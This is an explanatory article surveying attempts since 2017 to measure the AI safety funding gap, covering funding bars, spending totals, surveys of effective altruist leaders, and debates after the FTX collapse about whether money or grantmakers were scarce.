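# Surveys and landscape reports on the AI safety funding gap

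## What a funding gap is and how it can be measured

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It includes technical research, such as methods for testing models or keeping their behaviour in line with what their developers intend, as well as policy research, training programmes and advocacy. AI companies and governments fund part of it. Much of the rest depends on philanthropy, particularly a few donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Since 2017, researchers, grantmakers and independent analysts have tried to establish how much good AI safety work, if any, goes unfunded. Most of their reports measure spending or opinion. Few measure a shortfall, and each defines AI safety differently.

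### The funders

Five funders recur in these reports. The largest, Open Philanthropy, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its evaluators rank projects, and donors decide how far to defer to each evaluator. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, many of them to individuals and new projects, from 2017 until its managers decided to close it. EA Funds (2026) announced the closure together with a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and shut down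 when FTX went bankrupt that November. Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs private funds for them. According to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, its AI team had six grantmakers going into 2026.

### Why a gap needs a bar

A funding gap is the cost of work that meets a stated quality standard, minus the money available for it. The gap can be calculated only after someone sets this standard, called the funding bar, which is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant.

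In a hypothetical case, five projects each ask for $1 million. Evaluators rate the projects' value per dollar at 9, 8, 6, 5 and 3, and donors have $2 million to give.

| Funding bar | Projects that qualify | Cost | Money available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9, 8 | $2 million | $2 million | zero |
| 5 | 9, 8, 6, 5 | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| None (every request counts) | all five | $5 million | $2 million | $3 million |

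The projects and the money are the same in every row. If C(b) is the total cost of all projects rated b or higher and M is the money available, the gap is C(b) − M, and a negative result is a surplus. Lowering the bar b can only add projects, so the gap grows or stays the same. Anyone who surveyed only the two funded projects would find no shortage. The example also shows the difference between average funding and marginal funding, which is the next dollars given. The two funded projects have an average rating of 8.5, but the next million would go to a project rated 6.

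GiveWell works in global health, not AI safety, but it is a useful example because it publishes its funding bar. It expresses the bar as a multiple of the good done by giving cash to poor households. GiveWell (2021) defined "room for more funding" as the total amount that could be spent on the opportunities it had found at or above that bar. Its example included two malaria programmes that could each use $5 million and were eight times as good as cash, and a cash programme that could use $20 million. At a bar of eight, the room for more funding is $10 million, because the cash programme falls below the bar.

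In November 2021 GiveWell forecast a surplus for 2022, with $870 million available against $740 million of needs. By July 2022 it expected to receive only $500–600 million and to find about $750 million of grants at least six times as cost-effective as cash transfers, a shortfall of roughly $150–250 million (GiveWell, 2022). Falling financial markets had cut the expected donations, and researchers had found far more to fund than the year before. In response, GiveWell planned to set its bar at ten times cash. This shrinks the measured gap by excluding grants between six and ten times cash, although those grants are worth as much as before.

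The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports AI safety, published a comparable calculation in August 2023 in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*. The fund's managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average score passed a threshold. For the calculation, they ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. Funding everything above 2.5, the threshold until July 2023, would take about $5 million over the next six months. Funding everything above 2.0, the threshold before November 2022, would take $7.5 million. The fund had about $1 million in reserves and firm promises, so its gap was about $4 million at the higher threshold and $6.5 million at the lower.

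The managers also gave fictionalised examples of what they would fund at each level. With $1 million, they might pay a machine-learning PhD for a year's work on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. They would be likely to fund a computer scientist who wanted to change field after an earlier safety grant had produced no substantial results only if they had $7.5 million. A donor can reasonably want to fill the $4 million gap but not the remaining $2.5 million. The estimate is rough because the managers scored carefully only near the threshold, they assumed that applications would keep arriving at the same rate and quality, and some of the grants were for biosecurity.

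Many funders set their bar for grants according to their budget, which makes a funding gap hard to measure. Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, from January 2023, describes how it did this for its longtermist grants, which cover AI safety, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. Staff estimated how much they could spend each year if the capital was to last 20 to 50 years. They then ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months, divided the ranking into tiers, and looked for the tier at which spending would reach a sustainable level. About 40% of the money in those grants would have qualified outright under the new bar, and about 70% under looser conditions. GiveWell also said that it had in the past tried to set its bar so that grants roughly matched donations. A funder that does this will report almost no gap at its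 own bar in any year, however much money it has, because it moves the bar until the gap closes. To detect a shortage, an analyst has to hold the bar fixed while the money changes, or use a bar that doesn't depend on the budget.

An independent bar is hard to set. In principle, a funder could estimate how much each grant lowers the chance of a catastrophe and reject any grant below a set value per dollar. Open Philanthropy considered this the better method in theory but reported that its attempts had not produced numbers it trusted enough to act on. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an older review that appeared in July 2026, covers the possible strategies and rates the most rigorous, randomised trials, as impossible. The ratings behind any AI safety gap are therefore grantmakers' judgements, and two competent grantmakers can disagree about C(b) even when they agree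 on b.

A single figure for a funding gap can also be ambiguous, because people may mean different things by a gap. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) distinguishes three meanings. A strict gap assumes that money beyond some amount achieves nothing, which, according to the article, probably no one believes. A relative gap ends where the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, so it shrinks when a better alternative appears, even if the organisation has not changed. A robust gap ends where returns drop so steeply that its size stays the same across a wide range of alternatives.

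A companion piece, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017), argues that returns usually fall smoothly as funding grows. Organisations tend to take their best opportunities first, the next one is seldom much worse, and money that arrives too late for this year's programme can go into reserves or new staff. One rule of thumb, which the Centre took from Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, is that ten times the money might accomplish twice as much. If returns fall this way, there is no clear point at which a charity stops needing money. A statement such as "this charity is $5 million short" still helps donors avoid all giving to the same place, but it suggests that the value of further donations drops sharply at $5 million, when it usually declines gradually.

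### Five kinds of evidence

The simplest evidence is total grant spending, which several authors have calculated for AI safety by adding up the entries in funders' public databases. The main technical risk is double counting. The Long-Term Future Fund said that about 40% of its past income came from Open Philanthropy, so adding the two funders' grants together counts that money twice unless the analyst subtracts the transfers.

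A shortfall cannot be calculated from even a perfectly accurate spending total, because the total covers only M and leaves out C(b). In the invented example, spending is $2 million in every row. If three more projects rated 9 applied tomorrow, spending would still be $2 million, but the gap at every bar would be $3 million wider. Spending can also rise while more good work goes unfunded. When Open Philanthropy raised its bar in 2023, it expected its longtermist funding to stay flat or grow, because good proposals were increasing faster than its budget. It is easy to use one quantity in place of the other. GiveWell reported that its room for more funding had grown from about $200 million in 2020 to an expected $450 million in 2021, but it had not tracked needs against a bar in 2020, so its figure for that year was the money it had directed. Part of the apparent growth may come from the change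 of measure.

Polls about bottlenecks ask leaders or researchers for their opinions on what holds the field back, and the answers usually come down to two labels. A field is funding-constrained if extra money would add more than extra skilled people would, and talent-constrained if extra people would add more. These labels compare two inputs without measuring the size of a funding gap, so a talent-constrained field can still have a $2 million gap at a sensible bar. Respondents' answers are also affected by what they have been looking for. *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argued that effective altruists had found funding gaps because they had mostly searched for them.

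Exchange-rate questions are meant to put a price on such opinions by having respondents say how much money they would trade for a hire, a researcher or some other good. If the director of an AI safety group would rather lose $1 million in donations than her latest recruit, she values that recruit at more than $1 million, but only for her organisation at that time. The value may be high because the recruit is exceptional or because the organisation already has plenty of money, and her answer doesn't show which. Nor can anyone use it to calculate the cost of unfunded projects elsewhere.

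Lists of organisations' stated needs come closer to measuring a shortfall, since they name projects and amounts, but their standard for what counts as a need is weak. GiveWell's *Top Charities' Room for More Funding* (2019) defined the funding gap as the amount a charity believed it could use effectively, minus what its regular donors would probably give. This used the charity's own belief in place of the bar, although GiveWell had already vetted the charities. A list that accepts any organisation's request without vetting corresponds to the bottom row of the table. Rejected applications are better evidence, because a grantmaker has judged them. After its August 2023 appeal, the Long-Term Future Fund published disguised versions of the most promising proposals it had turned down for lack of money, each based on one to three real applications. These examples show that fundable work went without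 a grant from this fund, but some applicants may have found money elsewhere, and the examples don't show the size of the total shortfall.

Models of absorptive capacity estimate how much a field can spend in a year without falling below a stated quality bar. The modeller estimates how fast organisations can hire and how many new ones will start, then compares the resulting capacity with the donations likely to arrive. Analysts built such a model for AI safety in 2026. This method can show a funding surplus, which the other methods are not designed to find. But capacity depends on the quality bar, just as the gap does (in the example, it is $2 million at a bar of 8 and $4 million at a bar of 5), and it can grow with effort. GiveWell judged in 2021 that its biggest obstacle to finding more good grants was having too few researchers to look for them.

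### Biases in the answers

Most surveys of the field rely on people who chose to answer or whom the organisers invited, and few draw respondents at random from a known population. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers are short of money. If half of those 100 answer a survey about funding, but only a tenth of the other 900 do, 50 of the 140 replies will come from researchers who are short of money. The organisers would report a share of 36% when the true share is 10%. Invitations can instead make the share look too low, for instance if the organisers invite only the heads of well-funded groups.

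Surveys that reach only the people and organisations still in the field suffer from survivorship bias, because they miss those who left for lack of money. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and funded 263. A survey of its grantees a year later would leave out the applicants behind the other 615. That figure doesn't measure unmet need, because many of those proposals probably failed to meet any reasonable standard and some of the applicants will have found other support. But the group includes anyone who gave up on AI safety after being refused, and neither a survey of current staff nor a database of grants would include those people.

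Some respondents benefit from reporting a funding need. The Long-Term Future Fund's estimate of August 2023 was part of an appeal for donations, and only its managers could see the applications behind it. In their favour, they published their method and told donors who knew of a better use for the money to give elsewhere. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, was also raising money when he wrote that the new fund could deploy several times its seed grant of about $1 million. He also bet that a lot of philanthropic money would soon arrive and that the field had too few organisations to use it. Both claims may be true, since a field can have good uses for a few million dollars but not yet for billions. Readers still have more reason to trust Lundin on the shortage of organisations than on how much his own fund could spend, because the shortage doesn't strengthen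 his case for donations.

The wording of a question can distort a survey's results as much as the choice of respondents. Suppose 80% of respondents agree that interpretability should receive "more resources". One may have meant new donations, another more senior researchers, and a third a transfer of staff from another research area, with no increase in the total. If the question imposes no trade-off, respondents can also agree that every area should receive more. The 80% is then evidence that respondents think well of interpretability, but it is compatible with a funding gap of any size, including zero.

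## Early counts and the view that people were scarcer than money, 2014 to 2022

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, published by the Centre for Effective Altruism in February 2017, was an early attempt to add up what the whole field spent. It counted the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the risk that AI far more capable than people causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. In 2014 nearly all of this work took place at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which together spent $1.75 million. The total rose by 87% to $3.28 million in 2015, then doubled to $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes. The paper forecast 60% growth to $10.5 million for 2017, although later writers have cited about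 $9 million for that year.

The author included projects that described themselves as AI safety work or that people in the field identified as such. The count excluded near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science on related problems such as software verification. If an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, the author estimated the safety share from its list of projects. The author counted money in the year it was spent, which could be later than the year it was granted. For example, the author assumed that recipients of the 2015 research grants from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. For AI companies, the author estimated how much time individual researchers gave to safety, partly by talking to them, and assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including computing.

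This way of pricing company staff makes the field's growth look faster than it was. Several researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If someone left a lightly funded nonprofit post for OpenAI, their recorded cost would rise about tenfold, even if their work stayed the same. The author also called the 2017 forecast a very loose guess. It relied on assumptions about how fast new research centres could hire, which the author had not checked with the centres, and it left out the next round of Future of Life Institute grants.

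The author identified several gaps. Budgets for AI strategy, which covers long-run questions about how society should handle advanced AI, grew by only about 20% in 2016 while the field's total doubled. The author worried that the field would later lack people to advise policymakers and to keep safety researchers in touch with each other and with other AI researchers. There was also little dedicated outreach, mainly because organisations feared framing the subject badly. The author inferred these gaps from how money was spent and did not look at unfunded proposals, so a small strategy budget could mean either that donors had turned down good projects or that few people had proposed any. The author leaned towards the second explanation, since the route into non-technical work was harder to define and improve, and suggested a master's or PhD course as a remedy. The closest thing to a warning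 about money was a note that many academic grants would end in 2018, which might create a "funding cliff".

### Comparing the estimates for 2017, 2019 and 2020

In 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), Benjamin Todd estimated from Open Philanthropy's grants database that about $40 million went to AI safety in 2019. He put risks from AI at about 10% of effective altruism funding that year, against 44% for global health. His figures for the movement's money and staff dated from early 2020, and he asked readers to treat them as extremely rough.

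The philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for spending in 2020. That fivefold range is precise enough for his point, which was that humanity spends very little on its own survival. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he said that humanity spends more on ice cream than on all efforts to prevent an existential catastrophe.

The 2019 estimate is almost four times the 2017 forecast of $10.5 million. Growth alone could explain the difference, since $10.5 million becomes $27 million after two years at 60% a year, and $42 million at the 2016 rate of doubling each year. But the two figures also measure different things. The 2017 study included safety researchers at AI companies, who are left out of a count of philanthropic grants. A grants database also usually records a multi-year grant entirely in the year it was awarded, while the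 2017 study tried to spread such money over the years of work.

The totals also depend on how the funder categorizes its grants. In 2019 Open Philanthropy listed a $2.65 million grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". It listed $4.8 million for 80,000 Hours, which encouraged people to take up AI safety careers, under capacity building for global catastrophic risks. Including or excluding the 80,000 Hours grant would change a $40 million total by 12%. Since nobody applied both methods to the same year, it isn't possible to tell how much of the difference comes from scope and how much from growth. Ord's range doesn't settle this because it contains both figures. All three estimate spending, so none of them can show a shortfall.

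### What leaders would pay for a hire

In the same years, 80,000 Hours asked the leaders of effective altruist organisations whether they lacked money. It first surveyed 16 organisations in August 2016 and published their answers in *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017). It then ran two larger surveys, mostly at the EA Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting in Oakland. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) received replies from 38 of the 44 people approached, and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) received replies from 37 of 55.

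In both surveys, respondents put a monetary value on a hire. In 2018 they had to think of a typical recent hire and say how much money they would need today to be indifferent to that person doing no work, for them or anyone else, for three years. The 2017 question was worded slightly differently and concerned a hire who had not been available for a further three years.

| Type of hire | Median, 2017 | Median, 2018 | 10th to 90th percentile, 2018 |
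|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | $1 million (24 answers) | $3 million (27 answers) | $380,000 to $20 million |
| Junior | $250,000 (23 answers) | $450,000 (26 answers) | $60,000 to $3.2 million |

The median value for a senior hire tripled between the two years while the average fell from $8.2 million to $7.4 million, though 80,000 Hours described the results as very similar. The answers were few and varied widely, so they support only the loose conclusion that most leaders valued their recent hires at well above their salaries.

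In 2018, 80,000 Hours included one question directly about AI safety, asking how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical safety research job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, and the middle 80% ranged from $350,000 to $8.2 million. The median for someone able to join an AI strategy team was $1.4 million. 80,000 Hours warned that these answers depended on what respondents thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have imagined cuts to that year's grants in the same field, and others a reduction in global health spending thirty years later. Respondents who imagined the later reduction would give a higher figure even if they valued the researcher no more than the others did.

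Leaders also rated their organisations' constraints from 0 to 4. In 2018 the average was 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding, close to the previous year's 2.6 and 1.1. The Centre for Effective Altruism ran a similar survey with 80,000 Hours in 2019, and 33 of 56 people replied. *Is EA bottlenecked*, a critical essay by agent18 on a personal website, gives that year's ratings as 3 out of 5 for talent and 1 out of 5 for funding. Many of those leaders added that they lacked managers or the time to train new staff, problems that more donations or applicants would not quickly fix.

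Leaders in the 2017 survey also estimated how much more good their organisations would do over three years with twice the funding, or with twice as many applicants of the same quality. The medians were 28% for funding and 40% for applicants. A 28% gain is substantial, and it doesn't fit the idea that further donations were nearly useless. Another 20 people at the forum guessed how much more good a well-informed donor would do with $1 billion than with $100 million. Their median was 4.5 times as much. Karnofsky's rule of thumb, that ten times the money accomplishes twice as much, implies a much faster decline in returns.

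Few of these respondents worked on AI safety. In 2018, ten were working on the long-term future, a category that includes AI, and most of the others worked on priorities research, movement building or animal welfare. One commenter on *Survey of leaders in the EA community*, the forum post about the 2017 results, complained that the sample leaned towards organisations concerned with the far future and so did not represent effective altruist leaders in general. That is a serious problem for the survey's ranking of causes, but it makes the sample slightly more relevant to AI safety. Survivorship bias is a bigger problem here, because 80,000 Hours tried to reach every organisation that committed effective altruists had founded and that had full-time staff, so every founder in the sample had already raised enough money to pay people.

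### Objections to the exchange rates

Readers soon asked why organisations that valued a junior employee at hundreds of thousands of dollars hired slowly and turned away applicants who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours replied in October 2018 with *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, which explained that the survey had asked about people who had already joined and proved themselves. Organisations still have to find, train and learn to trust a future hire, which takes senior staff time, and the hire may not work out. Small organisations can also absorb only a few new people a year without damaging the team. In the discussion that followed, the person who wrote the survey question said its framing was probably a mistake.

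One commenter thought this defence undermined the survey's purpose of helping people choose between working at these organisations and donating to them. Every overlooked burden of hiring strengthens the case for donating, because a donation doesn't take up a manager's time. An 80,000 Hours staff member agreed that job seekers should use a lower figure, but thought the correction was small. If recruitment takes a month of senior time, and senior time is worth five times as much as junior time, recruitment uses the equivalent of five of a junior hire's 36 months, or about 14%. The two still disagreed about the time spent managing someone after they were hired, which the staff member believed respondents had already subtracted.

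80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) set out possible explanations for the high estimates. They might simply be wrong, since most people seemed to have answered within a couple of minutes. Candidates might also really differ greatly in value. In one invented example, managing any new employee costs $100,000 a year. An employee who produces $150,000 of value adds $50,000, and one who produces $110,000 adds $10,000, so a 36% difference in output becomes a fivefold difference in net value. An organisation could therefore rationally value its last hire highly and reject the next applicant.

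The explanation most relevant to a funding gap is that some of the organisations could raise money easily, so they lost little by forgoing a donation. 80,000 Hours accepted that, if so, their answers would be very poor evidence of what staff were worth. It drafted a replacement question in which respondents choose between an unusually good applicant and a sum of money for whichever organisations they nominate. The answers could then reflect the value of money to groups that were short of it. In 2024, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* covered the value of hires again, with a new set of respondents.

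Some organisations were clearly short of money in 2018. Commenting on 80,000 Hours' *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018), a leader at the research group Rethink Priorities wrote that funding, management capacity and the fear of growing too fast all limited his team more than a lack of applicants did. He had turned away people he would have liked to hire. Jon Behar of The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes giving to the global poor, said that money was overwhelmingly its limiting factor. Neither organisation specialised in AI safety, so their experience doesn't establish a funding gap there, but it does show that an average rating of 1.5 can hide large differences between organisations.

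### The argument over talent and money

80,000 Hours had been arguing since 2015 that people were scarcer than money in effective altruism generally. Its reasoning, as summarised in Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints*, was that the movement had access to large sums from members who took well-paid jobs in order to donate and from philanthropists outside it. For AI safety, according to agent18, 80,000 Hours relied on Open Philanthropy's assessment that there was enough funding.

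The argument depends on money arriving faster than people. A wealthy donor can decide to give within weeks, whereas an organisation may need more than a year to find, select and train someone, and has to start again if the appointment fails. Until then, extra donations go unspent. Several leaders in the 2017 survey doubted that spending more would solve the problem. One wrote that suitably qualified people "just don't really exist". Another guessed that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by about 10% and total costs by about 30%. If so, an organisation with a $1 million budget that normally hired five people a year would spend an extra $300,000 a year to hire one more person every two years. That is $600,000 per extra hire, more than the median leader would have paid for a junior employee in 2017, although the respondent who gave these estimates also expected higher pay to make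 existing staff more productive.

The essayist Vipul Naik questioned whether the shortage was real, suggesting that organisations that cannot find staff may be paying too little. The leaders' answers give this some support. Several worried that higher offers would force them to raise everyone's pay or would look bad to donors, but neither worry shows that higher pay would fail to attract staff.

A stronger reply is that training costs money. When 80,000 Hours asked leaders how they would spend more on attracting talent, their suggestions included training programmes with proper salaries, university chairs, fellowships and more trials for researchers whose fit was uncertain. The 2017 funding study predicted that the Future of Life Institute's grants would produce trained technical researchers whom larger centres could recruit when the projects ended. Grants awarded in 2015 were therefore meant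 to relieve a shortage of people in 2017 or later.

The high values leaders placed on people also make training look like a good use of donations. Suppose a programme spends $50,000 on each of 20 participants, and only one becomes a safety researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field. The programme has cost $1 million and produced someone the median respondent in 2018 valued at $2.5 million. A field can therefore be short of people this year partly because nobody paid to train them three years ago. Whether this amounted to a funding gap depends on whether good training programmes lacked donors, and the leaders' surveys had no question about that.

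80,000 Hours was less confident about money than its slogan suggested. In its 2017 report, it estimated that the main individual donors to organisations supporting the movement gave $11.1 million a year and would increase this by about 28% a year. Many of those organisations had been growing at over 50%, so 80,000 Hours warned that they could run short within five years unless they found new donors, and that there might be little money ready for new projects. In April 2019, it stopped recommending the general term "talent constraint" and advised people to ask which specific skills were lacking for a given problem.

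### The 2022 compilation

By 2022 there were several surveys of people who were interested in AI safety but did not yet lead anything. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a forum post from that year, drew on some of these surveys to find out what kept people from becoming safety researchers. Only 2 of 61 respondents (about 3%) said they would seek funding as a next step after AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, a result the post described as surprising. The vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship, and many intended to read more or to apply for or finish a degree.

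The answers don't show that newcomers had little need of money. Fellowships usually provide funding, as do paid internships and doctoral places with stipends. The respondents were planning to get their money from an employer or a university, as most people do at the start of a career. Applying for a grant makes more sense for someone who already has a research project, and few people have one at the end of an introductory course. The question was also about plans, so a respondent who could not afford to leave a job might have listed further reading as the next step without mentioning money.

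Other evidence also favours career stage over low demand. The compilation drew on an early 2021 survey by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, in which people working in industry were more concerned about funding than academics were. The post described this result as surprising too, but an academic can often take up a new research topic on an existing salary, while an engineer may have to give one up. The sample was far from random. A former AI Safety Support employee estimated that half the replies came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Even so, the result suggests that interest in funding varies with a person's position.

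The Long-Term Future Fund also received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023, a period that began before FTX collapsed. Even allowing for weak proposals and those on other subjects, there would not have been so many if hardly anyone in the field had wanted money.

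## Reviews and polls after the collapse of FTX, 2023

The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, according to McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023). The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the field about $7 million in all of 2022. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, AI safety groups lost these grants and the larger sums they had expected to follow. In July 2022, the Future Fund's leaders had reported disbursing $132 million across all causes in roughly five months, with another $25 million on the way. Some of that money probably never reached its recipients, and some recipients may have left theirs unspent in case they had to return it.

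*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023) puts the loss at several hundred million dollars a year for all longtermist causes. This is the difference between the money available after the collapse and what Skoglund and Jona had expected a year earlier, so most of it is money that nobody had yet given. The paper gives no separate figure for AI safety. The field had received about a quarter of the FTX fund's early payments, so if the fund had gone on to give $300 million a year in the same proportions, AI safety would have received about $75 million a year.

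Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments in November 2022, then resumed around the end of the year with a higher bar. Its best guess was that only about 55% of its recent longtermist grant money would have cleared the new bar. It was responding to the collapse of FTX, but also to a fall in Meta's share price and a growing number of good proposals.

### The claim that grantmakers had run short

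In July 2023 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that money had become the main constraint on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. For years, grantmakers had told him that they could fund every project they found promising and still have money left. In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, he wrote that this had reversed within the past month or two. He had heard that Lightspeed Grants, a new programme funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, had far more applications above a basic standard than it could fund, and that the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported his own research, could not afford all the grants it wanted to make.

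Wentworth concluded that donors who had held back should now give, and that taking a well-paid job to donate might make sense again. He thought grants for training and recruiting newcomers were less useful, because they would add researchers whom nobody could pay. He did not know whether the shortage would last, since researchers might have moved into a newly popular field faster than donors had. He was not a grantmaker, and said he was mostly passing on what he had heard in conversation.

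In the comments, one applicant to the Lightspeed round reported that about 600 applicants had asked for roughly $150 million in total, or $350 million at most. The programme had planned to distribute $5 million, so the gap was $145 million if every standard request counts as a need. Another commenter used a rough model to estimate the demand for high-quality work at $2–3 million, with a range from $25,000 to $25 million. The central estimate implies a surplus of $2–3 million, while the top of the range implies a gap of $20 million. Nobody published the cost of the applications that met Wentworth's basic standard, which was presumably lower than the second commenter's.

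One commenter thought FTX itself had caused much of the demand for funding, because its money and low bar had encouraged people to start projects and enter the field, and they still needed funding after it collapsed.

People were slow to learn of the shortage. *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, a LessWrong post from August 2023, describes about six months of asking people whether to do alignment research or to earn money to donate. None of them had said the field was short of money. The post calls for each funder to publish its funding position, even as a rough impression.

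### Too little money or too few grantmakers

Some commenters on Wentworth's post thought Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, was short of staff rather than money. One had heard from its employees at a conference that they had too few qualified grantmakers to hand out money fast enough. Another replied that money did seem to be the limit, since Open Philanthropy had just raised its bar for grants because less money was available.

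Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote in a September comment on Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety and that there were many potential projects it would be excited to fund. But she was the only person there who worked primarily on grants for technical research, and she had no team. She had not invited open applications because she could not have kept up with them. She had spent her first few months in the role, from November 2022, evaluating applicants who had lost FTX money.

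Linchuan Zhang, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, doubted that a lack of staff was the full explanation. He was not sure that Open Philanthropy was trying very hard to hire, and he thought it might prefer to save money until it had a clearer strategy. His doubt is reasonable, since Open Philanthropy reported more than doubling its staff, to around 110, and nearly doubling its annual giving, to more than $750 million, over about two years. An organisation growing that fast could probably have had more than one technical AI safety grantmaker by 2023 if it had prioritised this earlier, though few people have the necessary expertise.

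Whether a funder is short of money or staff time matters a great deal to donors, though a rejected applicant would notice little difference. Another $1 million for Open Philanthropy would have added to money it lacked the staff to spend, while the Long-Term Future Fund could have used it for applications its managers had already evaluated.

The shortage probably also affected some applicants more than others. According to one commenter on Wentworth's post, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135, averaging $38,000. Checking a small grant can take nearly as much work as checking a large one, so a funder with little staff time has a reason to favour established organisations. The commenter concluded that individuals and small projects were shorter of money than organisations. Another commenter thought it mattered more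 whether grantmakers already knew the applicant.

### Whether more money would buy useful work

Wentworth wanted private donors to give more, but when a commenter suggested government funding, he replied that he would rather have none. The commenter asked him to imagine $100 billion a year for alignment. Wentworth expected that much money to attract many projects that were nominally about alignment but useless for solving it, and that would soon make up more than 90% of the field. The people running these projects would then decide which work counted as successful, and eventually who received grants. Newcomers would learn from them, and outsiders looking for an expert would usually find one of them. He thought cancer research had survived some waste because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, while alignment has no comparable test.

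One critic answered that these problems come from the size of the funding and the difficulty of the science, so they would affect private money too. He argued that alignment had fewer researchers than linguistics, a relatively small field, and was far from the size at which more money stops helping. He also thought that private grantmakers already relied on superficial signs of quality. He gave French mathematics as an example of publicly funded success, crediting the country's many secure academic posts for its large share of Fields Medals. Another commenter objected that it is harder to check whether an alignment paper has anything to do with reality than to check a mathematical proof. Someone else said that machine learning is huge and largely publicly funded, and still makes good progress. Wentworth replied that progress is easiest to measure on problems people can see coming, and that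 the most dangerous problems are not among these.

Both sides were arguing about sums thousands of times larger than the reported shortages, so Wentworth's objection gives little reason to think another $5 million would have been wasted. It gives more reason to distrust application counts, which many weak projects can inflate.

### People without organisations to join

Hobbhahn drew on his experience of hiring for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation he had recently founded, and warned that his position made him biased. He thought Apollo's current hiring round had enough good applicants to start a handful of new organisations. Training programmes and established groups were also rejecting people he would have liked to see employed. Independent research was an alternative for only a few of them, since people with families or existing careers were seldom willing to take the risk.

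He guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as places. The lower figure covers people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting, and the higher one adds those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He had no solid method, and because his impression came from several organisations' rejections, he may have counted some people more than once.

Skoglund and Jona cite an estimate of roughly 300 full-time technical researchers in September 2022. If the lower ratio meant there were another 300 suitable people, employing them at the $100,000 to $300,000 a year that Hobbhahn suggested for each member of a new group would cost $30–90 million a year. Hobbhahn did not make this calculation, and funders might not have wanted to pay for all of that work.

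Some people thought the field lacked research leaders and mentors to guide new organisations. Hobbhahn replied that a new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work, and that many fairly junior researchers would already make good mentors. Ben West, another commenter, suspected that most people able to found an organisation would achieve more as managers in an existing one. Cotra's comments also weaken Hobbhahn's claim that very little would be lost by trying and failing. She said new organisations with inexperienced founders often brought complications and took up scarce staff time, so Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for them than for training grants to the same people.

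Thomas Kwa supported Hobbhahn with examples of a funding shortage. The Center for AI Safety had stopped hiring because it lacked money, and FAR AI, another research organisation, could hire only one engineer over the following few months. Fewer than half of the latest participants in MATS, a research training programme, had received funding for independent research. Vaidehi Agarwalla replied that independent research might not suit many of those participants, and that an organisation's inability to hire shows a funding bottleneck only if the organisation is effective enough to deserve to expand. Kwa defended the two organisations by citing their published papers, but later added that their impact was too uncertain to establish a bottleneck. They agreed that the organisations lacked money, but whether their work met a reasonable bar remained open.

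### The October 2023 review

Skoglund and Jona published their review, a by-product of another strategy project, on 2 October 2023. They labelled it "hot takes for discussion" and said they had taken many figures at face value, often from forum posts. They asked more than five people with inside knowledge for feedback, who did not necessarily endorse the claims. Unusually for this subject, they gave a level of certainty for each group of findings.

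| Finding | Kind of evidence | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Four new grantmaking bodies committed $8.5–9.7 million for 2023 | Planned spending | High |
| The Survival and Flourishing Fund would give $30–42 million in 2023, up from about $18 million | Expected spending | Medium to high |
| The Long-Term Future Fund would be short by $450,000 a month for six months | Shortfall | Medium to high |
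| AI safety might have more funding gaps than in previous years | Mostly opinion | Low to medium |
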